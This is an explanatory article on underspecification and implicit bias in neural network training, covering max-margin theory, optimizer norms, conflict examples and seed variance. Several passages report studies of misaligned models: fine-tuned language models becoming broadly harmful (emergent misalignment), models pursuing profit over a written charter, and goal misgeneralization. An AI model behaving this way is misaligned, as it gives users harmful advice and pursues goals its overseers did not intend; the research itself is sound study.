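# Predicting and steering which solution a neural network learns from the geometry of its training endpoint

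## Why training data leave the learned behaviour open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines an input, such as an image or a sentence, with the weights over several layers of arithmetic and returns scores that a program converts into a label, a next word or an action. Training searches for weights that make these outputs match a collection of examples. If the network is large enough, the search usually succeeds, and the trained network often gets every example right. But many different settings of the weights can get every example right, and the functions they compute can give different outputs for inputs outside the collection. To know how a network will behave in use, one has to know which of these functions it learned.

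### Loss and gradient descent

Training works by lowering a loss, a single number for how badly the network's outputs match the examples. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that returns one score f(x) for each input x. A positive score counts as a prediction of +1 and a negative score as a prediction of −1, so the product y·f(x) is positive exactly when the network is right. The usual loss for such a task is cross-entropy loss, which with two classes is the average over the training examples of

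log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))).

An example with a score of 3 contributes about 0.049 to the loss if the score is on the correct side and about 3.05 if it is on the wrong side. Raising a correct score from 3 to 6 lowers the contribution to 0.0025. No finite score brings it to zero, so training can always lower the loss a little further by making correct scores larger.

Gradient descent does the lowering. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases, and each step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the step as

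θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights together, η for the step size (also known as the learning rate) and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Other optimizers, such as Adam, rescale the step for each weight separately. Many training runs also include weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights that penalises large ones. None of these rules uses any information about inputs outside the training set.

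### Many functions that fit

A training-consistent solution is a function or behaviour that fits all the training data, whatever it does on other inputs. There are usually a great many. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and the equation does not determine which one to choose. Modern networks are often in the same position because they have more weights than training examples.

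Having many weight settings that fit the training data is a problem only when they compute different functions. Some compute the same function; for example, swapping two units of the same type in a layer changes the weights but not the outputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) therefore defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on inputs from a different source. A conflict example is an input on which two rival solutions give different answers.

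Training data can leave the learned behaviour open even in a model with only two unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model, whose unknowns were the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D, to case counts from the first weeks of a simulated outbreak. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the counts determine only that difference. Two pairs of values that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

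The same team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, two copies gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Some of that gap probably arises because ObjectNet is hard. Average accuracy there was 26%, and classifiers that are often wrong have more ways to differ. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the pixelation result, which also shows why the usual test on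 fresh examples from the same source as the training data cannot determine which solution a network has learned.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the wrong solution fits the data best. One skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had already marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the skin alone might not, so the most accurate predictor on those data had to use it. When a problem is underspecified, a good solution fits the data as well as a bad one, but training may still return the bad one.

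### A two-feature example

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a model of this situation small enough to calculate with. A stable feature predicts the label everywhere, while a shortcut feature predicts it in training but not after conditions change. In bird photographs, for instance, the bird's body might be the stable feature and the landscape the shortcut. Each example in their model has a stable feature equal to the label, a shortcut that is several times larger and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a few hundred coordinates of random noise.

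A still simpler version drops the noise and makes the shortcut agree with the label every time. Each example is a pair of numbers, a shortcut feature of size 3 and a stable feature of size 1, both with the sign of the label. Positive examples are (3, 1) and negative examples are (−3, −1). The model's score f(x) is w₁ times the shortcut plus w₂ times the stable feature. For every training example, y·f(x) = 3w₁ + w₂, so any pair of weights that makes this sum positive classifies all the training data correctly. The table gives four such pairs and their scores on a conflict example, in which the shortcut has flipped but the true label is still +1.

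| Solution | w₁ (shortcut) | w₂ (stable) | Score on training example (3, 1) | Score on conflict example (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3, wrong |
| Mostly shortcut | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | −1.8, wrong |
| Mostly stable | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3 | 1.8, right |
| Stable only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3, right |

All four have exactly the same training loss, 0.049. They would stay tied if the training set had a million more examples of the same two kinds, but one conflict example would break the tie, because no model that relies mainly on the shortcut could then fit every training example.

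The same kind of tie can occur in language models, between motives instead of features. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to choose which ship to send on a trading run. In all 8,192 training examples, following a written charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. Before this stage, the team had trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who pursue profit. When the charter and profit favoured different ships, the first group chose the charter's ship 90% of the time and the second group chose the profitable one 92% of the time. The earlier documents had therefore determined which motive the models followed where the later training data left it open. When the team replaced 164 of the later examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive,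 the figures fell to 13% and 46%. Yet when asked about the charter in ordinary chat, the charter-trained models gave much the same answers with or without those 164 examples in their training.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between two models fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences. One came to favour affordable goods and the other pro-American positions, depending on the documents each had been trained on beforehand.

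This matters for the goals and dispositions of AI systems because good conduct throughout training is compatible with several motives. The forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can produce radically different behaviour in deployment. An agent may even pursue the wrong goal competently, a failure that *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes to several goals fitting the training data equally well.

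### Implicit bias, margin and the terminal phase

When the loss does not distinguish between solutions that fit the training data, the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. Its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called implicit bias. The simplest case is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to numerical targets. Vardi explains that when many weight settings fit perfectly, gradient descent with small steps ends at the one closest to its starting weights, even though the loss does not include that distance.

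The details of the training procedure can therefore alter the result. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) study simplified networks in which each layer only multiplies each feature by its own number. Earlier work showed that idealised training of such networks from very small starting weights ends near solutions that use few features. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis to training in finite steps and calculate how the step size affects this bias.

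When a classifier can fit all the training examples, cross-entropy loss has no minimum. Doubling both weights in any row of the table doubles the scores and cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025 without changing any prediction. The weights can grow indefinitely, but their ratio can converge, and a measure of that ratio has to ignore the weights' overall size. The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A model's margin is the smallest margin among its training examples, with the size of the weights fixed. If size means Euclidean length, √(w₁² + w₂²), and the length is fixed at 1, the shortcut-only model has a margin of 3 and the stable-only model has a margin of 1.

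The max-margin solution is the one with the largest margin for a given size of weights. Vardi's survey describes Soudry and colleagues' proof that when a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss moves the proportions of the weights towards those of the max-margin solution. In the two-feature example, that solution relies mostly on the shortcut. The norm is the rule for measuring the size of the weights, and changing it can change which solution has the largest margin.

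The theorem describes a limit, and a real training run stops short of it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call the last part of training the terminal phase. It begins when the network first classifies every training example correctly and continues while the loss is still falling. In practice they put its start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit. From then on training accuracy stays nearly constant, but the weights are still moving, and the balance between rival features can shift with them.

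### Endpoint geometry and behaviour

Endpoint geometry is a collective name for three kinds of measurable properties of a network at the end of training. The first two are margins and the arrangement of the last-layer features, the list of numbers the network computes from each input just before classifying it. Papyan and colleagues found that late in training the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class points spread out symmetrically, a pattern they named neural collapse.

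Endpoint geometry also covers the shape of the loss surface around the final weights. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move, and low sharpness is called flatness. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. A lower value means a simpler solution in a broader basin.

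These are facts about a trained network on its training data, so linking them to its behaviour on new inputs, such as whether it follows the shortcut on a conflict example, requires proof or experiment. For neural collapse, the evidence for such a link is mixed. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new images and resistance to small adversarial changes in the input both improved as collapse progressed, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) presented several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data.

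### Prediction and control

The practical questions are whether one can predict which solution training will reach, given the data, the architecture and the optimizer, and whether one can change it. Theorems answer much of the first question for simple linear models, but the evidence for large language models is mostly experimental and covers less.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain becomes broadly harmful. They fine-tuned five language models on bad advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the rate of unsafe answers in that domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the two rates followed nearly the same curve across models, so the rate in medicine was a usable predictor of the rate in home repairs, for example. This method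 is limited because it requires measuring the trained model first.

Their results on control are mixed. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training length mostly moved models along the curve, so reducing harm elsewhere also weakened learning of the trained behaviour. Restricting training to the later layers changed this trade-off for unsafe advice but not for flattery. All their runs used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so they don't show what a different optimizer would do. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that changing the optimizer could make a considerable difference, and that researchers should design optimizers for the kinds of solution they reach as well as for speed. Their demonstrations are small. In one, a small network that learned three versions of a digit-recognition task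 in turn forgot less with the Shampoo optimizer than with AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent.

To find out which solution a particular network learns, an analyst first lists the rival solutions and finds conflict examples that tell them apart. Where theory allows, the analyst then calculates what the optimizer tends towards. This calculation usually describes a limit, so the analyst also checks whether training ran long enough for the limit to be a fair guide, and measures the endpoint itself. The same steps apply to language models and agents, but the theoretical support is weaker, so the analyst has to rely more on tests of behaviour. If the solution is unwanted, the analyst can intervene by changing the data, the loss, the optimizer or the part of the network that training is allowed to alter.

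## Writing down the rival solutions and testing which one was learned

Suppose a network has to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in its training data is properly nested, like (()()), and every invalid string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit these data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Conflict examples are strings on which the rules disagree, such as )(, which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

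In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on a million bracket strings and tested them on 1,000 conflict examples, all of which a network that counts brackets accepts and one that checks nesting rejects. All 270 networks got at least 99% of ordinary held-out strings right, but on the conflict examples most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Single-layer networks never learned nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the weight decay and the random seed.

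### Building the test

The bracket test is easy to interpret because the two rules agree on every training string and disagree on every test string. The test strings also have the same symbols and range of lengths as the training strings, so the two sets differ in little except the property being tested. The same approach works for other tasks. If a pixel revealed the digit in training, the analyst can put it on the wrong digit, and if the goal was always in one corner of a maze, the analyst can move it.

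With more than two candidate rules, the analyst needs conflict examples for each pair. When a task has two labels, at least two of any three rules must give the same answer to a given input, so no single type of conflict example can separate all three.

The analyst should settle the scoring before training, including which answers count for which rule and how consistent a network must be to count as following one. Choosing the questions after seeing the answers can inflate a result. In Betley and colleagues' original experiments on emergent misalignment, the eight questions the team chose this way gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while the 48 it had registered in advance gave 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

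### Why held-out accuracy cannot separate rivals

If two rules disagree on a fraction q of the inputs from the training source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most q. In the bracket task q is zero, so a larger held-out set would not help tell the rules apart. In natural data q may be small but not zero, so the few conflict examples in a held-out set have almost no effect on the average accuracy.

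Differences in held-out accuracy between runs are often noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found pairs of runs whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so picking a seed by its held-out score was almost the same as picking one at random. But Jordan found large, real differences between runs when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

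A model with a high held-out score can even perform worst on other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with several seeds, and the seed with the lowest error rate on familiar speech had the highest error rate on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The best-known demonstration of this method on natural language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. In it, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

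One shortcut that works well on MNLI is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The conflict examples came from the HANS test set, which includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The words are the same, but the first sentence does not imply the second. MNLI has two labels for pairs without an implication, "contradiction" and "neutral", and McCoy and colleagues counted either as no. On the conflict examples, random guessing would score 50%, and a model that always followed the shortcut would score 0%.

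| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All word-overlap conflict pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every run failed on passive sentences, so an analyst would have learned as much from one run as from 100. But with swapped subjects and objects, an analyst who looked at only one run could have concluded either that BERT is completely insensitive to word order or that it is usually sensitive to it, depending on the run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the better and worse runs in separate basins of the loss surface.

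D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 image classifiers agreed on ordinary photographs but not on pixelated ones, turned this kind of comparison into a general protocol. They retrain a model several times with a small change, such as a new seed, confirm that ordinary accuracy stays the same, and test particular behaviours. They then check whether the test results vary widely, whether ordinary accuracy predicts the variation, and whether the variation reflects systematic differences between models.

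In one application, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the gender a model associated with each profession and US employment statistics varied much more, from 0.3 to 0.7. A model's accuracy on the similarity task poorly predicted how closely its gender associations matched those statistics.

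The check for systematic differences matters most when the test groups are small. Ten skin-condition classifiers varied more in accuracy on two skin types than they did overall. The team shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for one skin type (p = 0.29) but less easily for the other (p = 0.03).

### Two grammar rules and the data that decide between them

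MNLI is a natural dataset, so nobody can list every rule that fits it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used artificial sentences with exactly two competing grammatical rules, then varied the data to see what determined which rule the network learned.

In their main task, a small transformer turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't". The training questions were all like the first example and the conflict examples were all like the second, so the hierarchical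 rule scores 100% on the conflict examples and the linear rule scores 0%.

Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each dataset for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary questions was perfect and steady in every run. On the conflict examples, some runs settled while others swung up and down until training ended. To measure the swings, the team tested each run every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation,

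TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where Accₜ is the accuracy on conflict examples at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 1/150, or 0.007. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 0.6. The measure therefore separates a single late change of rule from continuing oscillation. Stable runs in this experiment ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mix of data.

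The training questions could not determine which rule the network learned, but other sentences in the training set did. In part of the data, the network only had to repeat a statement. Some of these statements contained a centre-embedded clause, which interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In others, the extra clause came at the end. Without any centre-embedded statements, the network learned the hierarchical rule with none of the 50 random seeds. When all the statements were centre-embedded, it learned the rule with most seeds. This is probably because a language model has to predict each next word, including verbs. If the subject always comes just before its verb, the model can rely on the previous word. But if a clause of varying length separates them, tracking the structure of the sentence helps the model predict the verb.

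Mixing the two kinds of statement destabilized more runs and made the outcome depend on the seed. When one statement in ten was end-branching, for instance, some stable runs learned the linear rule and others learned the hierarchical one.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five distinct structures among the centre-embedded statements, training was stable but the networks memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The networks were small and had a vocabulary of 72 words, so the thresholds probably don't carry over to large language models. But the experiment shows that examples from a related task can determine which of two rules a network learns, even when the training set contains no conflict examples.

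### How many runs are enough

If a fraction p of training runs learns the unintended rule, the probability that none of n independent runs learns it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 20%, this probability is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 with five runs and 0.01 with 20 runs.

| Share of runs with the unintended rule | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Chance that 50 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
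| 10% | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.08 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

If none of five runs learns the unintended rule, the true share of runs that learn it could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With twenty such runs, that upper limit falls to 14%.

Like the mean, the median can hide this kind of variation, because the median of five runs stays high even when two fail. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of object. They reported the median accuracy over five seeds, which for their best model was above 95% on every unfamiliar kind. They note in a footnote that one of the five seeds did substantially worse, as did two of five for another model.

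In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting the share of successful runs separately from the average score among them. They reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model 80 times, each time retraining it on text that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of runs scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, so an average over both groups would describe neither.

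Varying the seed at only one stage of training can give false confidence in a result. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned them to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested them on angles that mixed the two groups. The pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed angles ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 runs reached 0.30. At that rate, 20 runs would have a 0.33 probability of producing no model that reached 0.30. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models again with 14 seeds each, most stayed close to their original accuracy. Someone who varied only the fine-tuning seed, starting from one poor pretrained model,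 would have seen consistent failure and might have blamed the task.

The sample of training data can matter more than the seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports experiments on training computer-using agents in which the seed alone accounted for at most 10% of the variation, and it recommends controlling which data the agent trains on first. On the hardest task, scores clustered around 0.09 and 0.80, but ten seeds provide only modest evidence of two separate groups.

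Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the next-word predictions of larger language models drift apart early in training and later move closer together, while those of smaller models never move back together. In the multiple-choice experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model three times larger scored around or above chance with every seed on the same 10% mix. But similar predictions on ordinary text need not mean similar behaviour on conflict examples. D'Amour and colleagues tested a much larger image model and found that the standard deviation of its accuracy across 30 runs was only 0.09 points on ordinary photographs but still 1.9 points on low-contrast versions. And among the 12 open language models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure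 code, two became broadly misaligned with both seeds tried and three with only one. The two that became misaligned with both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters, but one of the other three was just as large.

### When the test misleads

A network may follow a rule that nobody listed. In the bracket experiment, a third cluster of networks accepted any conflict string that began with an opening bracket. This rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, so an analyst listing rules that fit the data would have left it out. The networks used it only on the conflict strings. Its overall score lies between those of the counting and nesting rules and could be mistaken for a mixture of the two. Li and colleagues found the cluster by comparing the networks' answers string by string, which is a good reason to record individual answers as well as the overall score.

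Some networks do learn a mixture of rules. A score of 50% may come from a network that applies one rule to some sentence types and another to the rest, or from one that was halfway through switching rules when training stopped. Scoring each sentence type separately and testing several checkpoints can distinguish these cases.

Conflict examples can also be so strange that they test something else. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A standard classifier's first choice for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", and they concluded from many such images that these networks rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and included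 colours and fragments of outline. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

Shuffled patches are hardly natural images either, so this test has a similar weakness. The two experiments also measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that conflict images show which cue a network follows when cues disagree, which may differ from how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. An analyst needs conflict images to predict behaviour after a shortcut reverses. If the shortcut is expected to disappear instead, the analyst needs to measure how much recognition depends on each cue.

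A control set in the same style, where the rival solutions give the same answer, can show whether the style itself causes errors. HANS includes pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, and the 100 BERT runs scored between 93% and 98% on them. Those scores rule out a general failure on this style, but a model that labeled every pair in the style as an implication would also score well. Pairs in the same style with little word overlap and no implication would identify such a model.

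## Working out which solution has the largest margin

Conflict examples show what a network has learned, but only after training. For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its features, the training data and the optimizer are often enough to calculate beforehand what it will learn. The calculation starts from a theorem about gradient descent. For other optimizers, the main difference is the norm.

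### The theorem for gradient descent

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the max-margin theorem for gradient descent in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Size here means Euclidean length. The data must be linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights makes y·f(x) positive for every training example. The loss must be smooth, always fall as the score rises, and have an exponential tail, so that its slope shrinks like e^(−score) for large scores. Cross-entropy loss qualifies. The step size must be constant and below a limit set by the curvature of the loss and the size of the features. This limit is 0.8 in the two-feature example. The theorem holds for any starting weights.

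Under these conditions the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The weights therefore grow without limit while their direction tends to that of ŵ.

Finding the shortest weights with a margin of 1 is the same problem as finding the weights of length 1 with the largest margin, because only the ratio of margin to length matters.

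### Why the worst-placed examples decide

The proof is easier to follow with the labels folded into the features, so that each example x becomes y·x and a correct score is always positive. In the two-feature example, (3, 1) stays as it is and (−3, −1) becomes (3, 1) too. Once the scores are large, each example contributes about e^(−score) to the loss, and a gradient step moves the weights in the direction

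e^(−w·x₁) x₁ + e^(−w·x₂) x₂ + …

Each example therefore adds a multiple of itself to the weights, and the multiple is smaller when the example already has a high score.

Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 2. Their multiples are 0.37 and 0.14, a ratio of 2.7. If the weights grow tenfold in the same direction, the scores become 10 and 20 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. The examples with the lowest scores, known as support vectors, soon supply almost the whole gradient. Because the weights keep growing, the starting weights and the early contributions of other examples make up a shrinking fraction of them. In the limit, the direction of the weights is a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients.

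If we rescale the weights so that the lowest score is exactly 1, every example has either a score of 1 and a coefficient of zero or more, or a higher score and a coefficient of zero. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the shortest-weights problem, and in this problem any weights that meet them are the solution.

This argument assumes that the direction settles. To prove that it does, Soudry and colleagues substituted the log t formula into the gradient step. When a support vector's score is log t, its multiple is e^(−log t) = 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to about log t, which matches the formula. Because this growth is logarithmic, the direction approaches its limit very slowly.

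The exponential tail is essential for reaching the max-margin solution. If the multiples fell as 1/score², those for the examples with scores of 1 and 2 would have a ratio of 4, even after both scores grew tenfold. Examples with higher scores would therefore keep their influence. Soudry and colleagues report later work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin solution.

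The theorem also implies that further training can make a good solution worse. Suppose the stable-only model from the two-feature example, with weights (0, 3), continues training on the data it already fits. Each step adds a multiple of (3, 1), so the weights become (3c, 3 + c), where c grows during training, and the score on the conflict example (−3, 1) becomes 3 − 8c. Once c passes 0.375, the model gets the conflict example wrong. By then its training score has risen from 3 to 6.75 and its loss has fallen from 0.049 to 0.0012. With squared loss and a target score of 1, the same starting weights would lead to (−0.6, 2.8), the nearest weights that fit the data, and the model would still get the conflict example right.

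### Solving the two-feature example

Multiplying each input by its label leaves only one distinct training example, so the problem is to make w as small as possible subject to the single constraint 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

With Euclidean length, the largest-margin solution is the point on the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 closest to the origin. It lies in the direction (3, 1), which gives w = (0.3, 0.1). The shortcut contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the training score and the stable feature contributes 0.1. On the conflict example, the shortcut's contribution changes sign, so the score is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Scaled to length 1, this solution has a margin of √10, or about 3.16, slightly more than the shortcut-only model's 3.

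The max norm is the largest weight in absolute value. Raising the smaller weight to match the larger one does not increase this norm, so the two end up equal, at (0.25, 0.25). The shortcut supplies 0.75 of the score and the stable feature 0.25, and the conflict score is −0.5. The sum norm adds up the absolute values of the weights. It is smallest when all the weight goes to the feature that gives the most score per unit of weight, so the solution is (1/3, 0). The shortcut then supplies the whole score, and the conflict score is −1.

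All three norms give the wrong answer on the conflict example because they assign most or all of the score to the larger feature, which here is the shortcut. Euclidean length divides the score in proportion to the squares of the features' sizes (9 to 1), the max norm divides it in proportion to the sizes themselves (3 to 1), and the sum norm assigns all of it to the larger feature.

The choice of norm can change the answer when the stable information is spread over several features. Suppose each example has one shortcut feature of size 3 and five stable features of size 1. Under Euclidean length, the shortcut supplies 9/14 of the score and the stable features together supply 5/14, so the conflict score is −0.29. Under the max norm, the shares are 3/8 and 5/8, and the conflict score is +0.25. Two optimizers could therefore fit the same data perfectly but give opposite answers. If the shortcut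 were spread over the five small features and the stable feature were the large one, the max norm would give the wrong answer and Euclidean length the right one.

These results also depend on the units. If a preprocessing step divided the shortcut by six, its size would be 0.5, and the Euclidean solution would take 0.8 of its score from the stable feature. An analyst therefore has to use the features as the model receives them. If the model learns a constant term as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, that weight counts towards the norm, whereas a standard support vector machine leaves the constant out of the norm. The two versions agree in the two-feature example, where the constant is zero by symmetry, but in general they have different solutions.

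### How the optimizer sets the norm

Gradient descent is one of a family of methods called steepest descent. Each step moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for a step of a given size, measured in a chosen norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that training maximizes the margin measured in the same norm. Their theorem holds for any norm, any separable dataset and any starting weights, provided the loss is exponential and the steps are small enough. If several solutions tie for the largest margin, the theorem guarantees that margin but doesn't determine which solution training reaches.

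In the two-feature example, the downhill direction is always a multiple of (3, 1), and gradient descent moves in that direction. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry and moves along (1, 1), which is steepest descent under the max norm. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient and moves along (1, 0), which is steepest descent under the sum norm. Starting from zero, each optimizer moves in a straight line toward the solution calculated above for its norm.

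AdaBoost builds a classifier by adding up many weak ones. It is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with each weak classifier acting as a feature. With small enough steps, it reaches the largest sum-norm margin. But if each step's length is chosen to lower the loss as much as possible, the steps can become infinitely long and lead to a different solution.

The theorem's version of sign descent scales its steps with both the learning rate and the size of the gradient, while ordinary sign descent uses only the learning rate. In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) showed that ordinary sign descent maximizes the max-norm margin for cross-entropy loss with any number of classes, when the learning rate falls as 1/tᵃ with 0 < a ≤ 1.

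Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, does not change the norm in which gradient descent maximizes the margin. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* that gradient descent with momentum still reaches the solution with the largest Euclidean margin at a small enough constant learning rate, even when each step uses a random batch.

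The solution is harder to predict when the optimizer adapts the step size for each weight. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that on separable data these sums stay finite, because the gradients shrink so quickly. The early gradients therefore have a lasting effect on the divisor, and the final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size, in which case the data and the choice of optimizer are not enough to calculate it.

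### Adam

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. To compute each weight's step, it divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient and multiplies by the learning rate. A small constant ε added to the denominator prevents division by zero. When the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent and should maximize the max-norm margin.

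Soudry and colleagues had already compared Adam with gradient descent on a small two-dimensional dataset in which they multiplied one feature by 20. Gradient descent approached the solution with the largest Euclidean margin, but Adam's weights still pointed in a different direction after two million passes through the data.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam reaches the largest max-norm margin under these conditions:

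- The data are separable, the loss is logistic or exponential, and every step uses the whole training set.
- ε is zero, and no entry of the gradient is exactly zero at the start.
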